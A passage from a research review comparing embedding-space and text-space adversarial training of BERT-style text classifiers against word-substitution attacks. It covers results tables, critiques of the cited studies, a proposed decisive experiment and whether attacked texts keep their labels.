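| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 7.0% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 84.5% | 36.7% |
| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Convex hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 78.2% |

The box contains the whole hull and much extra space, yet it protected both models far better than the ball did. Covering the synonyms therefore seems to matter more for robustness than excluding other points. The extra space probably explains the box's lower clean accuracy, although the box method also trains differently, by calculating bounds instead of searching for an adversarial point.

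The ball may have been too small. Dong and colleagues normalised the vectors first. If they did this as Miyato and colleagues had, each number in a vector would have a standard deviation of about 1. Two vectors of 300 numbers with a correlation of 0.8 would then be about 11 apart, so a ball of radius 1 would miss nearly every synonym. In that case, the result shows that a ball works poorly when it misses the synonyms, but not how well a larger one would work.

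### FreeLB++ and longer shifts

Li and colleagues tried the larger ball on BERT. Their method, FreeLB++, removes the projection that FreeLB uses to pull the shift back after a step. With steps of length α, t steps can move the text's embeddings at most tα from their starting point, so the number of steps limits the shift in place of a radius. They used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, compared with the two that FreeLB used on several tasks.

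They also varied the radius directly for both FreeLB and ordinary PGD training. The clean accuracies suggest the results below are for AG News.

| Radius for the whole text | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
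| 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| No limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

A larger radius clearly helped against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, it helped PGD training but not FreeLB. FreeLB's clean accuracy fell slightly at the largest radius, although Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy rises with the radius.

The last two rows are identical because the shift never reached a length of 1, so the region was fairly small even without a limit. An AG News item has 44 words on average, and the attacker could change 30% of them, or about 13. A shift of length 1 spread evenly over 13 words would move each word by only 0.28.

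Moving further from the original embedding by taking more steps eventually lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both FreeLB++ and PGD without projection. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that distant points stop resembling the original text, which is the same problem as the opposite word in the toy example. FreeLB++ may tolerate more steps because, like FreeLB, it also trains on the nearer points it passes through.

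The extra steps also remove much of the speed advantage of embedding-space training. Thirty steps take roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about half as much as Ivgi and Berant's online TextFooler training on IMDB.

### Protection beyond the radius

A method with a much shorter shift suggests that coverage is not the main reason such training works. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) describes this method, FAT, which takes a single gradient step of length 0.2 for the whole text. FAT starts from a small random shift whose direction comes from the same text's shift in the previous epoch.

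They chose a single step because more steps hardly changed the direction of the shift. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, one-step and multi-step shifts had the same sign in over 90% of coordinates for most of the models they checked. Two random shifts would agree in about 50%. Extra steps without projection therefore seem to help FreeLB++ mainly by moving the text further in much the same direction.

FAT's starting shift is at most 0.05 long, so the total shift is at most 0.25. Spreading this evenly over an average IMDB review of 268 words would move each word by about 0.015. The closest two tokens in BERT-tiny are at least twice that distance apart, though FAT used a larger version of BERT whose distances may differ. FAT could instead concentrate the shift on a few words, but it could not reach a text in which many words had changed.

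After 30 epochs of FAT, BERT nevertheless had an accuracy of 70.8% under TextFooler, compared with 24.5% with ordinary fine-tuning in an earlier study. After only 10 epochs of FAT, accuracy under attack was 37.8%. The permitted shift was apparently the same size in both runs, so its size cannot explain the 33-point gain. The longer training may have made the model's output smoother even outside the region, or it may have moved synonyms closer together.

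Yang and colleagues also tried step lengths from 0.1 to 1. Robustness was highest at 0.2, and both clean and robust accuracy fell with longer steps, especially clean accuracy on QNLI. This differs from Li and colleagues' finding that a larger radius helped against TextFooler, but FAT trains only on the endpoint of a single step, so a long step leaves nearby points out of training.

### Training inside the hull of a word's synonyms

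The hull method in the earlier comparison is ASCC, short for Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination. It represents each word by a weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, and searches for the weights that do the most damage:

$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat w_{ik})}$$

Here s_{ij} is the j-th option for word i, v gives its embedding, and the ŵ values are unconstrained numbers that the attacker adjusts using gradients. The second formula makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 for any ŵ, so every result lies inside the hull and the method needs no projection.

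In the toy example, equal weights give the point (0.65, 0.70), which lies halfway between the word and its synonym and matches neither. With a linear classifier this would not matter, because the worst point of a hull is always at a corner, where there is a real word. In a deep network the worst point can lie in between. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

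$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero when one option has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal, so penalising it steers the attack towards real substitutions. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and attacked text.

The entropy penalty, at its standard setting, raised the CNN's accuracy on IMDB under the greedy attack PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training near the corners of the hull evidently helps more than training just anywhere inside it. A very strong penalty lowered accuracy under the genetic attack, and Dong and colleagues suggest that it kept the search during training from finding damaging points.

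ASCC also changes the distances between word embeddings. In ordinary embedding-space training, the model update treats the shift as a constant, so only the original word's embedding moves. In ASCC, the gradient reaches the embedding of every synonym with a non-zero weight. Dong and colleagues normally trained a new LSTM on the resulting word vectors, which they kept frozen. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors and 79.0% for the full method. Most of the protection therefore came from the embeddings, probably because synonyms had moved closer together in the directions that affect the prediction.

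### Synonyms of synonyms

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also train inside a hull, but they start from random points. Their method, DNE, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. A parameter of the distribution controls whether the points fall mostly near real words or near the middle of the hull. DNE then uses the gradient to move each point so that the loss rises, and trains on every point along the path.

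After training, DNE still replaces each word of an input text with a random point from the hull of that word and its synonyms. It does this 16 times and averages the predictions. If an attacker has changed "film" to "picture", the model samples from the hull of "picture" and its synonyms, which might include "photograph". Training on the synonyms of "film" alone would not have covered "photograph", so DNE widens the training hull to include synonyms of synonyms, usually with less weight.

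On IMDB, DNE was 75.4% accurate under a genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the wider hull and to 40.8% without the gradient search. It was 62.6% when training updated only the original word's embedding, which supports the idea that updating synonyms together helps.

The wider hull reduces clean accuracy if distant words get too much weight. In one setting, raising the weight of synonyms of synonyms from 2% to 50% of the weight given to direct synonyms increased accuracy under attack from 75.6% to 78.2% but cut clean accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6%.

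*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) uses a simpler method, giving all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code, so the distance between them is zero. This can give words with different meanings the same code if a chain of synonyms connects them. When Dong and colleagues grouped all connected words, accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both with and without an attack. ASCC scored 79.0% under attack and 82.5% on unaltered text.

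### Assumptions about the attacker's synonym list

A hull protects against the synonyms on its list, but a real attacker can use another dictionary or ask a language model for substitutes.

MixADA, which Si and colleagues introduced in 2020, depends on a list less directly. It starts with adversarial texts from a search program and applies mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels in the same proportions. In the toy space, an equal blend of the word and its synonym is the point (0.65, 0.70), labeled "positive". An equal blend of the word and its opposite is (0.7, 0.8), labeled half positive and half negative. Mixup therefore adds training points between examples without training the model to predict "positive" all the way to the opposite word. But the adversarial texts contain only the substitutions that the search program can make.

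| Method | Region used in training | Need for a synonym list |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ and FAT | Points along the gradient | None |
| ASCC | Hull of a word and its synonyms | In training |
| DNE | Hull widened to synonyms of synonyms | In training and in use |
| MixADA | Blends of original and adversarial texts | Through the attack used in training |

Li and colleagues tested how much the synonym list matters by giving the defender either the attacker's list or a different one drawn from GloVe. When TextFooler attacked BERT, ASCC's accuracy fell from 39.0% with the attacker's list to 28.2% with the GloVe list, and DNE's fell from 44.9% to 28.7%. FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list, reached 51.5% in the same benchmark.

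About 70% of the words in the defender's synonym list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender's list contained would be more useful, because training has to cover the attacker's synonyms.

Certified training usually needs a synonym list too. Many methods put a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms and calculate how far the output could move. Bouri and colleagues instead limit the slope and curvature of LSTMs and CNNs, which bounds how much a shift in the embeddings can change the output. However, the "certified" accuracies they report come from running attacks on texts the model already classified correctly.

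### Insertions, deletions and split words

Balls, boxes and hulls of this kind all keep the number of positions fixed, so shifting the embeddings of an n-token text cannot produce a text of n + 1 tokens. Padding the shorter text to the same length does not help much, because inserting a word moves every later token along by one position. If an attacker changes "Such an amazing movie!" to "Such an utterly amazing movie!", "utterly" takes the position of "amazing", "amazing" takes the position of "movie", and so on. Deleting a word causes the same problem by moving every later token back.

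A one-word substitution can also change the number of tokens, if the tokeniser keeps the original word whole but splits the new one. ASCC and DNE avoid this in networks that use one vector per word. In BERT, a synonym split into two pieces has no single embedding to use as a corner of the hull, so the method needs an extra rule for such words. Bouri and colleagues restrict their method to changes that preserve length and leave deletion to future work.

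Learned smoothness may still help with some of these changes. On IMDB, accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that mixes word substitutions with character edits, was 75.0% with FAT and 48.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Misspellings often split a word into more tokens, but the result does not show how many of the attacks used misspellings.

FAT gave much less protection against MAYA, an attack that combines word substitutions with rephrased sentences. Accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 4.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

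### Measuring coverage directly

Researchers could settle the question by measuring the substitutions that attackers actually make. For each altered text, they would divide the length of the whole shift in the trained model's embeddings by the training radius. They would then compare, at each distance, how often the same substitutions fool an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. If the trained model did better only on texts inside the radius, coverage would explain its robustness. If it also did better on texts several radii away, the explanation would have to be smoothness that extends beyond the region.

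The distances would need to be measured before and after training, because training might pull synonyms together. The test should also include words of opposite meaning at similar distances, where the prediction should change, because a model that ignores the difference between "good" and "bad" would look very robust if tested only on synonyms. Texts with a different number of tokens from the original would need to be counted separately, because this distance is not defined for them.

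## Head-to-head tests on text classifiers

Researchers can compare the two approaches by training the same model each way and attacking both versions. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 did this with BERT-era classifiers, and their results conflict. Text-space training produced the more robust models in one study, while embedding-space training did so by a wide margin in another. In the third, embedding-space training kept up with training on offline text examples only on long reviews, and did worse than training on online text examples on every dataset.

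### Text-space training ahead on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on the single-sentence reviews of MR. They tested three text-space methods: A2T, the A2T variant that takes its substitutes from BERT, and training on BERT-Attack examples. They also tested two embedding-space methods, PGD and a label-free penalty like the one in virtual adversarial training, both with three steps and a radius of 0.003. Finally, they tested two ordinary augmentation methods, which make new texts before training without searching for ones the model gets wrong. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some of the words and has a language model fill them in.

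The attack columns below give success rates on IMDB, so lower is better.

| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% | 93.5% | 79 min |
| A2T | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 92.6% | 1,601 min |
| A2T with BERT's substitutes | 65.3% | 43.7% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% | 92.7% | 1,494 min |
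| BERT-Attack | 72.8% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% | 92.6% | 1,495 min |
| PGD | 94.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 158 min |
| Label-free penalty | 91.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 93.2% | 163 min |
| SSMBA | 81.3% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 41.8% | 61.0% | 93.5% | 113 min |
| Back-translation | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 211 min |

On average, both embedding-space methods left BERT easier to fool than ordinary training did, and all three text-space methods made it harder to fool. The differences were smaller on MR, where attacks succeeded on average 62.0% of the time after ordinary training, 56.1% to 57.2% after text-space training, and 60.5% and 61.5% after embedding-space training.

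Altinisik and colleagues' results fit poorly with their argument that only text-space training can match the defence to the attack, since attackers work with text. The A2T attack succeeded less often after PGD training than after A2T training, both on IMDB (43.0% against 51.1%) and on MR (20.9% against 27.6%). The PSO attack takes its substitutes from a database of word meanings that none of the three text-space methods used, yet all three reduced its success rate on IMDB by 11 to 16 points, while PGD training raised it by 20 points.

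They also conclude that text-space training gives better robustness than ordinary augmentation, but their results support this only for SSMBA. Back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate on IMDB, 7.6 points below the best text-space method, and took about a seventh of the time. On MR, it was about level with text-space training. They suggest that a translation system can produce more varied rewordings of long reviews. Because back-translation did better on IMDB without searching for inputs that fool the model, it is hard to credit text-space training's gains there to that search.

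PGD training gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets and also helped on unfamiliar text. When models trained on MR classified Yelp reviews, PGD scored 88.2%, ordinary training 87.1%, and the text-space methods between 80.4% and 83.6%. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that word substitution made some training labels wrong. But embedding-space training does not always improve transfer, since the label-free penalty scored only 81.8% on the same test.

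To find out why PGD training helped, they trained BERT to tag parts of speech and checked whether the neurons most closely associated with each tag responded to words with that tag. For adjectives, the share of matching words rose from 2 of 15 after ordinary training to 6 of 10 after PGD training. For past-tense verbs, it fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5. They conclude that PGD training produces more specialised neurons, but the counts are very small and the verb result goes against that conclusion.

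Altinisik and colleagues define the success rate as a share of all samples, but three of their rates are higher than the model's clean accuracy. On IMDB, for example, the PGD model had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, but TextFooler's success rate against it was 94.7%. An attack can only turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so they probably divided by the number of texts the model had labelled correctly, unless the attacked sample was unusually easy. They also identify the model as BERT-small in their limitations section, although its clean accuracy is almost identical to what Ivgi and Berant got from the larger BERT-base.

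A bigger worry is that Yoo and Qi, who designed A2T, got the opposite result on the same dataset. In their experiments, A2T training cut TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 85.0% to 66.0%. In this comparison, the success rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. The two estimates of A2T's effect differ by about 25 percentage points, more than the gap between the best text-space average and the worst embedding-space average in the table.

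### Embedding-space training ahead under common attack limits

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT on AG News and IMDB. Every attacker faced the same limits on synonyms, changed words and similarity of meaning. The limit on queries to the model was 50 times the length of the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review. Defences that needed a synonym list had to use a different one from the attacker's.

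The next table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. "Adversarial text" means adding the output of an attack, run before training, to the training data. TAVAT is an embedding-space method in which the random starting shift depends partly on the word.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
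|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial text | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

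FreeLB++ did best in five of the six columns. It was slightly behind FreeLB, TAVAT and adversarial text under BERT-Attack on AG News, though gaps of one or two points mean little with 1,000 texts. It also had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets (95.1% and 93.2%, compared with 94.5% and 92.1% for ordinary BERT).

The ranking of adversarial text and the standard embedding-space methods, PGD and FreeLB, depended on the dataset. On AG News, adversarial text beat PGD under all three attacks and FreeLB under two. On IMDB, PGD and FreeLB beat adversarial text under all three. A likely reason is that a fixed set of added examples covers a much smaller share of the possible attacks on a 208-word review than on a 44-word news item.

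The comparison was not quite even. Li and colleagues gave FreeLB++ the number of steps that worked best against attacks, but they took the settings for existing defences from the original papers, and FreeLB's settings had been chosen for clean accuracy. The benchmark also left out online search, the strongest text-space method in Ivgi and Berant's experiments.

Two of the other defences, SAFER and RanMASK, run the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the outputs. SAFER swaps in synonyms, and RanMASK hides words. With averaged outputs, SAFER came close to FreeLB++ on IMDB, with accuracies between 38.5% and 40.0%. On AG News under TextFooler, the same SAFER model scored 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% when each copy's prediction counted as one vote. Li and colleagues explain that a single substitution seldom changes the vote, which leaves the search program without a signal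 to follow. They therefore used averaging in the main benchmark.

### Between offline and online text examples

Ivgi and Berant compared one embedding-space method, FreeLB, with text-space methods. Six of the text-space methods generated their examples offline, including the four that used random synonyms, and three generated them online. FreeLB's robust accuracy appears here beside the range for the text-space methods.

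| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% |
| Offline text, worst to best | 83.3% to 84.6% | 49.0% to 60.9% | 52.2% to 63.0% |
| Online text, worst to best | 84.0% to 85.3% | 67.4% to 78.9% | 65.3% to 68.7% |

On IMDB, FreeLB was slightly more robust than every offline method. Its lead over the best of them, which used eight random versions of each review, is within the variation between repeated runs, but that method slowed training by a factor of 8, compared with 1.8 for FreeLB. On BoolQ, FreeLB was more robust than only the text method that needs the least compute, which used a single random version of each paragraph. On SST-2, FreeLB was less robust than all nine text methods.

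In Ivgi and Berant's experiment, FreeLB raised robust accuracy on IMDB by 21 points, although they write in their review of earlier work that embedding-perturbation methods had improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy.

FreeLB ran without a limit on the length of the shift, with two steps on SST-2 and four on the other datasets. On IMDB and BoolQ, each step was 0.2 long and the random start was at most 0.2 long. FreeLB does not train on the last shift it calculates, so the furthest point it trained on was at most 0.8 from the original text. Four steps should make training about four times slower, and training on BoolQ was 3.9 times slower. Training on IMDB was only 1.8 times slower, which is closer to what two steps should cause, so one of the published numbers for IMDB may be wrong.

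The text-space methods had a large advantage in this test because their training used the same synonyms, filters and 10% limit as the attack, while FreeLB's training used none of these.

### The three studies side by side

| | Altinisik and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Ivgi and Berant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the embedding shift | At most 0.003 | Small for PGD and FreeLB; no limit for FreeLB++ | No limit; at most about 0.8 in practice |
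| Gradient steps | 3 | 10 or 30 for FreeLB++ | 2 or 4 |
| Text examples | Renewed during training | Made before training | Both kinds |
| Defender's synonyms | Partly the same as the attacker's | Different from the attacker's | Same as the attacker's |
| Limits on the attack | None stated | 30% of words on AG News, 10% on IMDB; similarity of at least 0.84; query cap | 10% of words; strict filters; 2,000 queries for each search |
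| Training cost on IMDB, relative to ordinary training | Embedding 2×, text 19× to 20× | About 10× for FreeLB++, judging by its steps | Embedding 1.8×, text 1.5× to 271× |
| More robust approach | Text | Embedding (FreeLB++) | Online text |

Accuracies cannot be compared across studies because the attacks differed too much in strength. Under TextFooler, ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 70.2% in Ivgi and Berant's attack space but 10.3% in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Only the ranking of methods within each study is informative.

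### Possible reasons for the reversal

The length of the embedding shift is the best-tested explanation. Li and colleagues varied the radius of the shift, apparently on AG News, while keeping the model and the attack, TextFooler, the same. Training with PGD made the model less robust than training on adversarial text at a radius of 0.01, but more robust at 0.1. FreeLB overtook adversarial text between 0.1 and 1.

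Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.003, which is smaller than any of these. Even if that limit applied to each token separately, a 300-token review could move by only about 0.05 in total. A larger radius might well have improved their embedding-space results, but they report only one. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 14 points higher against the PGD model than against ordinary BERT, and it is unclear how such a small shift could do harm. If the shift were too small to matter, the two models should have been about equally robust.

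In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) also blame the radius, arguing that word substitutions often fall outside it. As evidence, they show that original and altered texts form separate clusters near the model's output. This suggests that substitutions have a large effect on an ordinary model, but it doesn't measure the distance between input embeddings, which the radius limits. Their alternative trains on altered text from a search program and penalises the distance between the model's internal vectors for the original and altered texts.

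Making the text examples offline or online can alone also change whether adversarial text or embedding perturbations give higher robust accuracy. On IMDB, FreeLB's robust accuracy lies between Ivgi and Berant's offline and online results for the same best-first search.

The two studies that disagree most differ in both respects. Altinisik and colleagues compared renewed text examples with a very short embedding shift, while Li and colleagues compared fixed text examples with a long one. Each combination favours the approach that won in that study, and neither study shows how much each choice contributed to its result.

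Access to the attacker's synonym list probably matters too, but the evidence is incomplete. SAFER and the hull-based defences ASCC and DNE lost 11 to 16 points under TextFooler without that list, but Li and colleagues did not run this test on models trained on adversarial text. If Ivgi and Berant's best online model lost as much from an unfamiliar list, its accuracy on IMDB would fall to between 63% and 68%, barely above FreeLB's. However, the PSO results from Altinisik and colleagues suggest that training on adversarial text can help on long reviews even when the attacker's substitutes come from an unfamiliar source.

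As texts get longer, FreeLB seems to gain on training with offline examples but fall further behind training with online ones. It was behind every offline method on the short sentences of SST-2, behind most of them on BoolQ's longer paragraphs, and ahead of them all on IMDB. PGD and FreeLB also gained on offline methods between AG News and IMDB in the benchmark of Li and colleagues. But FreeLB's deficit against online best-first search grew from 3 points on SST-2 to 13 on BoolQ and 16 on IMDB. A plausible reason is that a long text has far too many altered versions for a fixed set of examples to cover, while online search keeps finding the ones that still fool the model. The datasets also differ in task and, for BoolQ, in the model, so length may not be the cause. Training on the same reviews cut to different lengths could test this.

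The limits on the attack are the least explored difference. Li and colleagues measured how ordinary BERT's accuracy fell as they allowed more synonyms and more changed words, but they compared the defences at only one setting per dataset. The defence that works best when the attack can change 10% of the words might not work best at 30%.

### Longer training and newer models

In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared their single-step method, FAT, with PGD training that took about the same time. PGD used five steps and ran for 10 epochs, while FAT ran for 30. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The results for ordinary training and PGD on the first three datasets come from an earlier study.

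| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 66.5% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% | 92.0% |

Most of FAT's lead on IMDB comes from the extra epochs. When Yang and colleagues trained with PGD for 30 epochs, as they had with FAT, PGD finished slightly below FAT and slightly above a version of FAT with random starting shifts, which scored 67.3%. Clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs, so a researcher who stops there may miss the later gain in robustness. In the older comparisons, Altinisik and colleagues trained for only four epochs and Ivgi and Berant for only three.

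With the longer schedule, embedding-space training takes more computation than it appears to. Each epoch of FAT needs two backward passes per text, so 30 epochs need 60, which is 20 times as many as three epochs of ordinary training. A2T's training time on IMDB was also about 20 times that of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues varied the number of epochs only for FAT and PGD. Ordinary training and text-space training might also produce more robust models if they ran for 30 epochs.

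Yang and colleagues also tested FAT against GBDA, an attack that has full access to the model and uses gradients to choose words. FAT raised accuracy under GBDA from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB and from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News. Its gains therefore do not seem to come only from hindering attacks that search by trial and error.

Embedding-space methods did much worse in a larger benchmark by Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They attacked every text in each test set, using the default settings of TextAttack, a standard software library. They compared PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT with methods that change how confident a model becomes and do not use adversarial examples at all. Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 100% for the correct label. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number, here about 10, before they become probabilities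 in training. Wang and Lin's own version, TTSO++, adjusts that number for each example. These are their results for BERT under TextFooler:

| Training | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
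| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

On MR, all three embedding-space methods left RoBERTa slightly less robust than ordinary training did. PGD also reduced the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, from 9.9% to 5.4%. PGD made RoBERTa's training 4 to 10 times slower, while TTSO++ added about 10% to the training time.

Wang and Lin set the maximum shift to 1, but this limit had no effect because they took only five steps of 0.03 from a start of at most 0.05, so the shift could never exceed 0.2. FAT's shifts are about as short, so shift length cannot explain why FAT did so much better. The reason could be that Wang and Lin trained for four epochs instead of 30, or that they used mostly short texts.

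The advantage of TTSO++ is also hard to interpret. Wang and Lin attribute it to better-calibrated confidence, but TextFooler uses small changes in the model's probabilities to guide its search. A method that alters those probabilities may therefore hamper the search without removing the model's errors.

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) extended these tests to a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. It used FreeLB as a baseline, with three steps and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6. The attacks mixed TextFooler with two similar programs and one that makes typing errors.

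| Dataset | Unaltered: no defence | Unaltered: FreeLB | Attacked: no defence | Attacked: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking facts) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |

FreeLB helped a great deal on FEVER and SIQA but did harm on the other two datasets. Abouzaid and colleagues suspect a mismatch between continuous shifts in training and word changes in the attack, but that would not explain the gains. Embedding-space training usually improves clean accuracy by a point or two, so gains of 25 and 30 points suggest that the FreeLB model and the undefended model differed in some other way. The undefended model also did better on HotpotQA when attacked than when not, which is another reason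 to doubt the results.

Abouzaid and colleagues' hybrid defence chooses between three other methods and may refuse to answer. Its best version refused 81% to 97% of the attacked questions and was 80% to 94% accurate on the rest. Those accuracies are not comparable with FreeLB's, because the FreeLB model had to answer every question.

None of these three newer studies trained a model on adversarial text from a search program, so they don't show how text-space training would have done under the same conditions. They do show that embedding-space training can do much better or much worse than the older comparisons suggested.

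### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would vary the suspected causes one at a time. It could use BERT-base, for continuity with older results, and repeat the main comparisons on a newer model such as DeBERTa. The datasets should cover a range of text lengths, for example SST-2, AG News and IMDB, with some IMDB reviews also cut to 50 and 100 words.

1. **Train eleven versions of the model.** Three would use PGD, with shifts of at most 0.003, 0.2 and 1, and enough steps to reach those lengths. Six would use text: random synonyms, offline search and online search, each once with the attacker's synonym list and once with a different list. The other two would use back-translation and ordinary training.
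2. **Give every version the same computing time.** One set of runs would get twice the time of a normal fine-tuning and another would get 20 times. Each method could spend its time on more epochs, more gradient steps or longer searches. Ordinary training would get the same time, which would show how much extra epochs achieve on their own.
3. **Tune every method equally.** Each would get the same number of trial settings, and the researchers would choose between them using an attack that does not appear in the final test.
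4. **Attack all the models in the same ways.** The final test would combine best-first search, substitutes proposed by BERT, and a gradient-based attack such as GBDA. A text would count as a failure if any of them succeeded. The researchers would run the whole test twice, allowing changes to 10% and then 30% of the words, and have people check the labels of a sample of the successful attacks.
5. **Repeat each run five times** and report accuracy over all the test texts, including those the model got wrong before the attack. The conflicting results for A2T show that single runs are not enough.

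The IMDB runs would take about 1,600 hours on one V100, an older GPU, based on the training times that Altinisik and colleagues report and excluding tuning and attacks. Online best-first search would need a separate trial, because one run at Ivgi and Berant's speed would take about 15 days. PGD should run for the same length of time for comparison.

The most informative comparison would be between online search and PGD with long shifts. If online search did better only when it had the attacker's synonym list, its advantage would come from knowing the list, and embedding-space training would be the better choice against an unknown attacker. If it also did better with the other list, using the same amount of compute, that would be strong evidence that a model learns something from real adversarial texts that it does not learn from shifted embeddings. Back-translation could still undermine both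 conclusions by matching the better method without searching for failures, as it did on IMDB in 2022.

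## Whether the examples are valid and the measured robustness is real

Accuracy under attack measures robustness only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts and the attack searches well enough to find adversarial examples when they exist. Either condition can fail, and the score is then misleading.

### When the label no longer fits

Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. The new sentence, "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study", is plainly negative, but its label was still positive. A model that classifies it as negative is right, but the test counts this as a failure.

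Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack used in several later comparisons, reports that people still classified the attack's examples correctly. These claims rested on small surveys. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, count two human judges for TextFooler, three each for BAE, BERT-Attack and PSO, and 20 for the genetic attack.

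Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid example, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that most of the attacks it compares fool classifiers but often fail to preserve the label.

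*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. For each of four attacks, crowdworkers judged 100 single replacements, each shown in an 11-word fragment rather than the whole altered text. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a seven-point scale. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements scored above 5, "somewhat agree".

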